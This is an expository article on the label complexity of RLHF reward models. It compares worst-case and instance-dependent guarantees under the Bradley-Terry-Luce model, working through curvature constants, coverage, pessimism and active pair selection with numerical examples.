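# How many human preference labels a reward model needs: instance-dependent and worst-case guarantees

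## Preference labels, reward models and what a guarantee promises

A reward model is a function that gives responses numerical scores, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of large language models fit it to human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then use it to grade far more responses than people could read. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, fit the reward model to people's comparisons, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

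Human judgements are expensive, especially when an expert has to read every pair carefully, as with medical answers. Theorists have therefore tried to bound how many a reward model needs, using either worst-case or instance-dependent guarantees. A worst-case guarantee covers every problem in some large class, so the hardest problem determines the number of labels. An instance-dependent guarantee varies with the problem, and can require far fewer labels when people's preferences are clear-cut. Comparing the two numbers requires knowing what the labels are supposed to achieve in each case.

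### From choices to scores

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator judged better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record how much better it was or why.

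To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Each response has a true reward r, and an annotator prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A pair's margin is the absolute difference between its two rewards. Annotators split evenly at a margin of 0, choose the better response 73.1% of the time at a margin of 1, and do so about 95% of the time at a margin of 3. The formula uses only the difference in rewards, so adding five points to every response leaves the probabilities unchanged. Labels therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores, however many are collected. Most of the theory starts from this model, although it is a strong assumption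 about people.

A language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of them and GPT-3 has 12,288. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of these features, r = θ·φ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. The difference in reward between two responses is then θ·z, where z is the difference between their feature lists. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) acknowledges this but freezes the features to keep the mathematics tractable. Much of the later theory also freezes them.

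Fitting then means choosing the weights under which the observed labels would have been most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Write y = 1 if the annotator chose the first response and y = 0 otherwise. The fitted weights maximise the sum, over all labels, of

y · log σ(θ·z) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(θ·z)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. For a single pair, if k of n annotators prefer A, the fitted reward difference is log(k / (n − k)), so 73 votes out of 100 give a difference of 0.99. If all 100 agree, the fitted difference is infinite. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of θ. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) uses a different estimator and clips the observed vote share before converting it into a reward difference.

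Because the pairs share features, a label on one pair also gives information about every other pair whose feature difference points partly in the same direction. The bounds therefore tend to depend on the number of features, d, rather than the number of pairs.

### What the labels are for

Four different goals appear in this literature, and authors do not always flag which one they have in mind.

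One goal is to recover the reward values. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels. Their measure counts errors more heavily in directions that the compared pairs cover well, so the weights can still be badly wrong in a direction that no pair covers.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to identify the preferred response in every pair of a given pool. They count a model as correct if θ·z has the right sign for each pair, so the model's scores can be far off as long as they rank each pair correctly.

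Chen and Tan aim to find the best response to each prompt. Their key quantity is the suboptimality gap, the true reward of the best response minus that of another response to the same prompt. A near tie between two mediocre responses doesn't make the best one harder to find, because the order of those two doesn't matter.

The last goal is a good policy, where a policy is a rule that selects a response for each prompt. A policy is naturally measured by its shortfall, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the selected one, averaged over prompts. Zhu and colleagues judge their methods by this shortfall. Chen and Tan call it simple regret and bound it by finding the best response.

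A reward model can identify the best response to a prompt and still rank the others in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and a fitted model scores them 1.8, 0.7 and 0.8. A policy that follows the model picks A and has no shortfall, but the model fails the every-pair goal because it ranks C above B. Zhao and Jun use a similar three-response example to argue that people should not judge a reward model by its top pick alone, since it is meant to convey the relative quality of all the responses.

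How strong that argument is depends on how the reward model is used. If a system samples several responses, always including one like A, and returns the highest-scoring one, misordering B and C does no harm. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model may produce only responses like B and C for a long time, and the training signal then comes from the misordered pair. Even then, any single mistake does little damage, because B and C differ by only 0.1.

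The opposite mismatch also occurs. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2.00, 1.99 and 0, and the model picks the second. It has failed to find the best response, but the reward of its choice is only 0.01 lower. Requiring it to find the best response would take many more labels, because they would have to resolve that 0.01 margin.

### One pair and a majority vote

Take one prompt and two responses, and let n annotators label the pair independently. The majority wins. If each annotator picks the better response with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, caps the chance of a wrong majority at e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). To keep that chance below a chosen δ it is enough to have

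n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The table takes p from the BTL model and rounds small results up to an odd number, so that no vote ends in a tie.

| Margin | Annotators who pick the better response | Labels that suffice at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 11 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 101 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 240,000 |

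When the margin Δ is small, the number of labels needed follows an inverse-square law. The logistic curve is then close to a straight line of slope one quarter, so p − 1/2 is about Δ/4 and the requirement is roughly 8 ln(1/δ)/Δ². Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of labels. The law is less accurate for the large margins at the top of the table, because agreement cannot exceed 100% and increasing the margin further saves few labels.

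The number of labels depends less on the confidence level than on the margin. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the count by about half. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) applies the same majority vote inside a longer algorithm that needs N comparisons all to be correct, which only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(N/δ). For a thousand pairs at margin 1, that means 93 labels per pair, compared with 29 for a single pair. Preference learning needs many labels mainly because of near-ties, and nearly every instance-dependent bound includes the inverse square of the margin or of a gap that plays the same role.

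These figures are sufficient but not necessary. An exact binomial calculation shows that 11 labels are enough at margin 1, and about 1,080 at margin 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number needed by a factor of two or more but gives the right scaling. Most bounds for realistic reward models are much looser than this one, so they are a safer guide to how the label count scales than to the count itself.

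### Two orders of quantifiers

An instance is one fully specified problem. Chen and Tan list its parts: the prompts and how often each occurs, the responses, their features, the true weights, and the proportion of the dataset that each compared pair takes up. The label complexity of a goal is the number of labels that suffices, or that any method needs, to reach it with a stated probability. The two kinds of guarantee then differ in the order of their quantifiers:

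- Worst-case: there is a method and a number n such that, for every instance in the class, n labels reach the goal with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Instance-dependent: there is a method such that, for every instance v in the class, there is a number n(v) of labels that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, make the same distinction for classification in general, where the two theories differ in whether the constants are chosen before or after the distribution. Choosing them after the distribution gives a weak guarantee by itself, because n(v) could be finite but unknown and enormous. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) notes that the constants in such rates must depend on the distribution, and that they absorb the complexity of the whole class of models. A fast rate with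 an unspecified constant can therefore be less useful than it looks. The useful instance-dependent results give an explicit formula for n(v) in terms of margins or gaps, as the single-pair calculation does.

Suppose the goal is to name the better response in a single pair, and the class contains every positive margin. No number of labels is then enough in the worst case, because for any n, some margins are too small for n labels to detect reliably. If the class excludes margins below 0.1, about 2,400 labels are enough for every pair in it, including those that needed only 29. If the goal instead allows a shortfall of up to 0.1, the same 2,400 labels are enough for every margin, since a wrong answer on a closer pair falls short by less than 0.1.

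Worst-case and instance-dependent results can also give different rates of improvement without contradicting each other. With a fixed small margin Δ, the expected shortfall after n labels is at most about Δ · e^(−nΔ²/8), which falls exponentially. If the margin is instead chosen to make this bound as large as possible at each n, then Δ = 2/√n and the bound is about 1.2/√n, which falls much more slowly. This worst-case margin shrinks from 0.2 at 100 labels to 0.02 at 10,000. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of many individual learning curves, and objects that it lets the worst distribution change with the sample size. A developer with one dataset and one population of annotators is on a single curve, but doesn't know which one.

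Some problems have no easy instances to exploit. *Instance-Dependent Bandit Convex Optimization in One Dimension* (Breuer, Bakhtiari and Jamieson, 2026) studies a related task without preference labels, in which a learner minimises an unknown convex function on an interval from noisy measurements. The number of measurements needed to locate the minimum to within a distance ε depends heavily on the function's shape. But finding a point whose value is within ε of the minimum takes on the order of 1/ε² measurements for every function, as in the worst case. This result does not carry over directly to reward models, but it is a reason to check the goal before expecting an easy instance to need fewer labels.

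### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the unknown margin

The guarantees so far are upper bounds, which give a number of labels that is enough for a particular method to succeed. A lower bound gives a number of labels below which no method can succeed. A worst-case lower bound shows that every method with too few labels does badly on at least one instance in the class, and Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this type for policies. Such a bound does not determine whether a particular problem is one of those instances.

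An instance-dependent lower bound gives the minimum number of labels that a method needs on one particular instance, provided the method is reliable on every instance in the class. This condition excludes a method that always answers A without collecting any labels, which would be correct whenever A is better. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) describes this combination of a universal requirement with an instance-specific bound.

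Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound of this form for the every-pair goal. For one pair, the bound is ln(1/(2.4δ)) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair coin. This divergence measures how quickly the two coins can be told apart by tossing them. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 19 labels on average at margin 1 and about 1,700 at margin 0.1.

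Both numbers exceed the 11 and 1,080 of the exact calculation because that calculation assumes the margin is known. Stopping at 11 votes is safe only if the margin is already known to be 1. At margin 0.1, 11 votes pick the wrong response more than 40% of the time. The inverse square also appears in larger problems. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) derives a lower bound on the number of noisy comparisons needed to put many items in order. The bound adds up one inverse-square term per item, based on the gap to the item's closest neighbour, with an extra factor that grows extremely slowly as the gap closes.

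### Bounds that one can compute

A developer cannot use an instance-dependent bound, however sharp, to decide when to stop collecting labels, because the bound depends on the margin, a property of the true reward that no annotator reports. That decision requires a data-dependent bound. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, distinguish bounds that use quantities of the unknown distribution, which help explain why some problems are easier, from bounds that use only quantities computed from the data, which can certify a particular fitted model. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (2023) likewise reserves the term "data-dependent" for bounds that can be computed from a single sample without knowing its distribution.

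After 100 labels on a single pair of responses, a 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 0.136 to either side of the observed vote share. If 70 annotators chose A, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84. All of it is above one half, so we can conclude at that confidence level that A is the better response. If 55 chose A, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.69, which includes one half, so we can't conclude which response is better.

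The calculation assumes that the developer planned to check the interval once, after exactly 100 labels. A developer who checks after every label, and stops as soon as the interval excludes one half, has many chances to stop on a random fluctuation and so needs a wider interval. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) uses a width that is updated with each label and stays valid under repeated checks. At 100 labels it is 0.26, and 70 votes are no longer enough to rule out an even split. The procedure also caps the number of comparisons at ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the smallest departure from an even split that the user cares about, so a near-tie cannot use up all the available labels.

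Zhao and Jun extend the test to a fitted reward model. They call a pair settled once the estimated reward difference |θ·z| exceeds the half-width of its confidence interval. Their formula for the half-width uses the true weights, but they show that substituting the fitted weights changes the half-width by a factor of at most about 1.5, given enough well-spread data.

Even then, the data are not enough, because someone has to say in advance how large the reward differences can get. The opening phase of one of Zhao and Jun's algorithms needs a lower limit on the slope of the logistic curve at the true reward differences. Zhu and colleagues build a confidence set for the weights from the observed comparisons, but they assume a maximum length for both the weights and the features. In both cases, the resulting bound contains a curvature constant that grows exponentially with the assumed maximum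 reward difference.

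## Worst-case guarantees and the constants inside them

Zhu and colleagues proved the standard worst-case results for reward models, assuming BTL annotators and rewards that are linear in d fixed features. No method can have a guarantee over this whole class of problems that improves faster with the number of labels than theirs. But their bounds contain constants that depend on how well the labelled pairs cover the features and how widely the rewards vary, and these constants can change the required number of labels by many orders of magnitude.

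### How fast the fitted rewards improve

Suppose the labelled pairs cover every direction in the feature space. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of labels, C is a constant that Zhu and colleagues leave unspecified, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the assumptions allow. The left-hand side is a data-weighted error, equal to the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the n labelled pairs. If the pairs leave some direction uncovered, the bound gains an extra term, which a suitable setting keeps to the same order.

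The proof compares the log-likelihood's gradient at the true weights with its curvature. Because annotators answer partly at random, the gradient there has a size of about √(d/n). The log-likelihood curves downwards away from the true weights at a rate of at least γ, so its maximum can't lie much further from them than √(d/n)/γ.

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of labels. Higher confidence takes few extra labels by comparison. With 768 features, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only raises d + ln(1/δ) from 771 to 775.

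### An accurate fit can still give a bad policy

A policy can depend on directions that the data cover poorly, where errors add little to the data-weighted error. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses, where the true weights on the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
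| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare A with B, and one compares B with C. The A–B labels are enough to estimate the second weight precisely, but the first weight depends on a single label. C's true reward is 1 higher than B's, so the annotator picks B by mistake with probability 26.9%. When that happens, the fitted first weight is roughly 1.4, about the largest value the length limit on θ allows, while the true weight is −1.

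The first weight equals A's score minus D's, and also B's score minus C's. If it is positive, A outranks D and B outranks C, so the policy picks A or B and loses at least 1. More A–B labels never correct this, and the expected shortfall stays at about 0.27 or more. Yet with 10,000 labels the mistake adds only about 0.024 to the data-weighted error, because only one labelled pair in 10,000 involves the first weight.

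Zhu and colleagues state that the maximum likelihood policy has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their written proof covers only n above 500, but they also simulated the example with 10 to 500 labels, and the policy failed there too.

### Pessimism and coverage

Their remedy is to judge each response by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the labels. Write f for the error bound on the weights and Σ for the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, where z is a pair's feature difference. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score of a response with features φ is

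θ̂·(φ − v) − f · √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)).

The subtracted penalty is large when few labels cover the direction from the reference vector v to φ. The score needs a reference vector because preference labels can't determine the absolute level of the rewards.

The policy that maximises this score has a shortfall of at most 2f · Λ. The coverage coefficient Λ is the square-root factor in the penalty, evaluated at the best response (with several prompts, at the average features of the best responses). The labels therefore have to cover only the direction from the reference to the best response, which is a much weaker requirement than accurate rewards for every response.

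In the four-response example, Zhu and colleagues take v = 0, which matches response C. The direction from C to D involves only the second feature, which nearly all the labels cover, so Λ is close to 1. The penalty rules out A and B, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism's success here depends on the choice of the reference vector v. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is B, which appears in every comparison. C and D differ from B in the first feature, which the data barely cover, so they receive the heavy penalty and the pessimistic policy picks A or B regardless of the single B–C label. It loses at least 1 every time, while maximum likelihood makes that mistake only about 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, but Λ is now about √n, so the bound no longer improves with more labels.

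Zhu and colleagues also see their analysis as a reason for the usual penalty on moving far from the starting language model, since the penalty keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. By the same reasoning, the penalty protects against errors in the reward model only to the extent that the starting model's responses are good.

### How a lower bound is built

Zhu and colleagues prove that no method of choosing a policy can improve on the √(d/n) rate in the worst case. For any method, there is an instance with coverage coefficient at most Λ on which the shortfall is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n).

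The proof constructs many problems that are almost impossible to tell apart. There are d/3 prompts, each with responses X, Y and Z. Every label compares X or Y with Z, and only a small share of the labels, 2/Λ², involves X. Each prompt has two versions, one where X is worse than Y by Δ and one where it is better by Δ. Everything else is identical, so only the X–Z labels help determine which version is true.

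For example, suppose each prompt has 50 X–Z labels and Δ is 0.2. Relative to Z, the reward of Y is then about 0.2, and the reward of X is about 0 in the first version and about 0.4 in the second. Annotators prefer X to Z about 25 times in the first version and 30 times in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The best rule is to pick X if it gets at least 28 votes and Y otherwise. A policy that follows this rule chooses the worse response on about 24% of prompts, for an average shortfall of about 0.05.

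With m X–Z labels per prompt, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions is about mΔ²/2. Setting Δ = √(2/m) makes this divergence 1, which is too small for any test to be reliable. Substituting the value of m gives Δ = Λ√(d/(3n)), which is the stated rate. Assouad's lemma, a standard result, then adds up the errors over the prompts, since the labels for one prompt carry no information about another.

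As in the single-pair case, the hardest gap shrinks as n grows. Gap-dependent bounds return to the square-root rate only when they allow this.

The lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ, but it lacks the factor 1/γ. All the rewards in the hard problems are close to zero, where the logistic function is steepest. The bounds therefore match only for a fixed reward range, and the lower bound doesn't show that a wide range requires more labels.

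### When few features matter

The factor d reflects the assumption that all the features might matter. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) assume instead that at most k of the d true weights are nonzero. They prove that the best possible squared error is then of order k log(d/k)/n rather than d/n.

The logarithm appears because we don't know in advance which k features matter. The number of ways to choose k features out of d grows roughly like (d/k)^k, and the logarithm of that is k log(d/k). With 12,288 features, of which 100 matter, k ln(d/k) is 481, about 25 times smaller than d. If 1,000 matter, it is only about 5 times smaller.

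The estimator that attains this rate fits a separate model for every possible set of k features and keeps the best, which takes too much computation to be practical. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. In general, Yao and colleagues can prove only that its squared error is of order √(k log d / n). If the data matrix also satisfies a condition on its spectrum, the rate improves to k log d / n, which is nearly optimal. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 requires 10,000 · k log d labels at the slower rate and 100 · k log d at the faster one.

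Whether preferences are sparse depends on the features. Yao and colleagues give the example of a reader who cares about a few keywords, with features that each record whether a word is present. A language model's internal features don't have such direct meanings. A preference that depends on one quality, such as politeness, may involve thousands of them, and rotating the feature space can make sparse weights dense.

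Their lower bound also replaces d with the rank of Σ, the number of independent directions among the labelled feature differences. If the responses differ in only 50 independent directions, the lower bound depends on 50 even when the model has thousands of features, but the labels then carry no information about any other direction.

### Explicit constants and non-linear models

Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to non-linear reward models, such as neural networks, but the extended bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, so even infinitely many labels would not guarantee the right weights. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term. The term comes from a sum of random labelling errors, each multiplied by the curvature of the network. The new proof removes it by using the fact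 that the errors average out to zero, which the earlier proof ignored when it bounded the sum as if they never cancelled.

The result requires the labelled pairs to cover every direction in the network's parameter space. Since n labels cover at most n directions, the condition fails when a network has more trainable parameters than labels, as large reward models do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound then guarantees nothing. They test their approach on a simulated running robot with a reward network of 84 parameters, starting from 100 labels.

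For linear rewards, their improvement is smaller than it first appears. They remove an extra term from the bound of Zhu and colleagues, who had already noted that the term can be zero when the data cover every direction. The more useful change is that the constant is now explicit. With full coverage, the data-weighted error is at most

(1/γ) · √((d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n).

With 768 features and reward differences of at most 1, the bound guarantees a data-weighted error of 0.1 at 95% confidence after about 2.3 million labels.

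Including the constants can also change which of two bounds is smaller. Suppose there are 12,288 features, of which 100 matter, with the same error, confidence and reward range. The sparse bound of Yao and colleagues has a constant of about 1,300 and requires more than 60 million labels, while the explicit bound that ignores sparsity requires about 33 million. Sparsity does make the problem easier, but at this size the constant from the proof increases the bound by more than sparsity reduces it.

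Zhu and colleagues report a similar reversal for rankings. When annotators rank K responses at once, a developer can fit the reward model to the whole ranking or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The bound on the squared error contains a factor of K⁴ (6,561 for nine responses) for the whole-ranking method but not for the split method. Yet the whole-ranking method has the smaller error in large samples, and it did better in their simulations with rankings of four and nine responses. They attribute the factor to a loose analysis, so a smaller upper bound is weak evidence that a method needs fewer labels.

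### The price of a wide reward range

The factor 1/γ is the curvature constant. The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference x is

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1 / (2 + e^x + e^(−x)).

The slope is smallest at the largest allowed difference R, so the curvature constant is 2 + e^R + e^(−R). It is about 4 when all rewards are nearly equal, 150 when R is 5, and 22,028 when R is 10.

Zhu and colleagues limit the features to length at most L and the weights to length at most B, so each reward lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Their stated error bound has LB in the exponent, but their proof uses 2LB, which is correct. With LB = 5, the correction raises the constant from 150 to 22,028.

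The table shows how the constant affects the number of labels needed for a data-weighted error of 0.1 with 768 features. The third column uses the explicit bound for linear rewards at 95% confidence. The last column uses the standard large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood, in which the average squared error is d/(n × slope). It assumes every labelled pair has the reward difference in the first column.

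| Largest reward difference | Curvature constant | Labels from the explicit bound | Labels from the large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4 | 1.4 million | 0.3 million |
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.3 million | 0.4 million |
| 3 | 22 | 43 million | 1.7 million |
| 5 | 150 | 2 billion | 12 million |
| 10 | 22,028 | 43 trillion | 1.7 billion |

The bound grows with the square of the curvature constant, while the approximation grows linearly with it. Much of the size of the values in the third column therefore comes from slack in the proof. The remaining growth is real, because very one-sided comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward difference.

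At a reward difference of 5, about 7 annotators in 1,000 pick the worse response, and at a difference of 6 about 2 or 3 do. Only those few dissenting labels distinguish the two cases. At a difference of 10, only one annotator in about 22,000 dissents, so a dataset of 10,000 labels on that pair will probably be unanimous. Such a dataset shows clearly which response is better but hardly constrains how much better.

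This matters when two good responses have each been compared only with a weak one. Suppose X is better than a weak response W by 10, and Y is better than W by 11. With comparisons against W alone, the only evidence that Y is better than X is that X loses to W slightly more often. By a rough calculation, detecting that difference with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 labels on each pair. If annotators compare X and Y directly, the margin is 1 and 29 labels are enough.

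Unlike lopsided pairs, near-ties need many labels to show which response is preferred, but each label gives the most information about the size of the difference.

### Choosing pairs for coverage

A learner that chooses its own pairs can avoid poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest labeling the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past labels. In the four-response example, that rule would quickly move labels from A–B to B–C. An even split of 58 labels puts 29 on B–C, which is enough to rank C above B with 95% confidence. The policy then picks C or D and loses at most 0.1.

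A classical theorem of experimental design, due to Kiefer and Wolfowitz, shows how far this can go. For any finite pool of pairs that spans d dimensions, there is a query design under which zᵀΣ⁻¹z is at most d for every pair z in the pool, and no design achieves a lower maximum. Multiplying the square root of that number by the data-weighted error gives a guarantee for every pair:

error in any predicted reward difference ≤ (C/γ) · √(d(d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

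In a fixed dataset, the corresponding factor has no upper limit. Choosing the pairs replaces it with √d, but the error still falls only as 1/√n, and the bound still contains the curvature constant. Published algorithms have the same weakness. A 2024 method by Das and colleagues adds exploration bonuses designed for linear models. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the explicit bound) lists it among the methods whose guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range.

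### Choosing pairs of similar quality

The example with X, Y and W suggests that comparing good responses with each other can avoid the exponential growth. Three papers from 2025 turn this idea into algorithms for online learning, in which the learner produces new responses, gets labels on them and updates its policy.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some earlier algorithms can take exponentially long. In one example, a single prompt has three responses with rewards 0, R and R − 2. The starting policy almost always produces the response with reward 0, and the learner compares each new response with one from that policy. The other two responses both win nearly every time, so the learner gives them the same reward and can't tell which is better. With probability at least 1/64, this lasts for up to e^R/2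 rounds if the starting policy produces those two responses rarely enough. For R = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Another of their examples shows that comparing responses of similar quality is not enough on its own. Three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the algorithm draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, with a bonus for uncertain responses. If it misses the best response at the start, the bonus favours the two bad ones, and the algorithm keeps comparing them with each other. These comparisons are close but give no information about the best response. With probability at least about 16%, the algorithm stays stuck for a number of rounds that is exponential in the assumed reward range divided by β, the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting policy. In practice β is often around 0.01 or 0.02, which makes the exponent very large.

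Li and Yan solve both problems by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The previous policy improves as the learner does, and the comparison addresses the uncertainty that led to the latest update. The method's regret, which is its total shortfall over T rounds including the penalty for leaving the starting policy, grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) times a polynomial in the reward range and the number of responses.

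For small β, this bound grows only slightly faster than the usual √T. Reaching an average regret of ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(2+β) rounds, so at ε = 0.1 a β of 0.02 adds about 5%, while a β of 1 multiplies the count by ten. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable. A more serious limitation is that their theorem covers a single prompt and treats every response as a separate unknown. Its bound includes the square of the number of possible responses, and that number is enormous for a language model.

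Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, applies the same idea in stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler provides one response in every pair. The learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler about as often as the best policy would. If the sampler is poor, winning nearly every comparison guarantees a response better than the sampler's by a constant amount, though it doesn't identify the best response. The improved policy becomes the next sampler. After about R stages, the sampler is good enough for the comparisons to be informative.

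Their key lemma says that if a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its shortfall is at most 20R times the gap between its win rate and the best response's. At R = 10, this factor is 200, compared with a curvature constant of 22,028. The final guarantee is that the policy's shortfall is at most ε after on the order of dR⁷/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class.

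The factor R⁷ is large, and it is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21. It is smaller than the squared curvature constant in the bound of Zhu and colleagues when R is above about 6.6. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and the squared constant is nearly 500 million. These comparisons ignore all the other constants, so they indicate only that the polynomial bound has its clearest advantage when preferences are extremely one-sided, as they can be for questions with a unique correct answer.

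SE-POPO's main theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class and that preference probabilities are linear in a set of features. If the reward is linear in d features, the probabilities generally are not linear in those same features, so the d in this guarantee can be larger than the d in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. An appendix uses a more general measure of complexity to extend the result to nonlinear probabilities.

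Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the opponent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model to provide the labels. After three rounds of training, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting version. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small.

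In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) assume a smooth reward function over a set of options and divide the labels into rounds. In each round, the learner asks about the pair it is most uncertain about, then discards every option clearly worse than some other option when the round ends. If the first round is long enough, each remaining option beats any other with a probability between 25% and 75%. The remaining rewards then differ by at most ln 3 (about 1.1), and the curvature constant drops below 6.

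For linear rewards, the number of labels needed to find a nearly best option is then of order d/ε², with no factor for the reward range. Kayal and colleagues note that this is the same order as when people give numerical scores instead of choices. Here ε is the most by which the best option's chance of beating the chosen one can exceed one half. For small ε, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 4ε, so stating the guarantee in terms of rewards changes the error bound only by a factor of about four.

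The guarantee holds only when the total number of labels exceeds a threshold T₀. The formula for T₀ still contains the curvature constant and implies that T₀ grows at least as the fourth power of that constant. For rewards between −5 and 5, the threshold is above 10¹⁷ labels. In practice the first round may discard bad options far sooner than the proof requires, but the theorem gives no guarantee for this reward range at any realistic number of labels.

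None of these algorithms can help with labels that a developer has already collected. But for a fixed dataset, the worst-case bound is often too pessimistic, because it applies the smallest slope to every pair. In large samples, each labelled pair contributes information in proportion to the slope at its own reward difference. If most pairs are fairly close and a few are extremely one-sided, the one-sided pairs contribute almost nothing, but they don't reduce the information in the others.

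## Fixed datasets: how reward gaps change the rate

The worst-case rate of 1/√n allows for reward gaps that shrink as the number of labels, n, grows, but the gaps in any single instance are fixed. For BTL annotators and linear rewards, Chen and Tan prove that the expected shortfall on a fixed instance eventually falls exponentially with n. How soon this happens depends on the size of the gaps and how well the labelled pairs cover them.

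### Estimating a comparison that nobody made

Chen and Tan call their method RL-LOW, for "reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights". It first converts the vote share on each compared pair into a reward difference, log(share / (1 − share)). The method assumes that no reward exceeds L in size, so it clips each difference to the range this limit allows. It then estimates the difference between any two responses, including pairs that no annotator compared, as a weighted sum of the observed differences.

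Suppose annotators compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The difference between A and C is then the sum of the two observed differences. If some annotators also compared A with C directly, there are two estimates of the same quantity, and any weighted average of them will do. RL-LOW picks the average with the least variance. In general, let z be the feature difference we want to know about, z_j the feature difference of the j-th compared pair, and s_j that pair's share of the dataset. RL-LOW chooses weights w_j that minimise

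Σ w_j² / s_j, subject to Σ w_j z_j = z.

The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to γ/n, where γ is the minimum value. If every label compares A with C, γ is 1. If the labels are split equally among the three pairs, the direct comparison gets weight 2/3, the route through B gets 1/3, and γ is 2. If half the labels compare A with B and half compare B with C, γ is 4. The route can also use comparisons from other prompts, as long as the feature differences add up to z.

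The minimisation has a closed form, γ = zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs. This is the square of the coverage factor in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score, but RL-LOW does not subtract a penalty for poor coverage. The weights differ for each comparison, but the resulting estimates all come from a single fitted θ. RL-LOW is in effect a linear regression of the log vote ratios on the feature differences, with each pair weighted by its number of labels.

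The "least variance" claim holds only if every label is equally informative, but with the same number of labels, the log vote ratio of a pair with a reward difference of 5 is about 38 times as variable as that of a near-tie. Maximum likelihood accounts for this difference, while RL-LOW does not.

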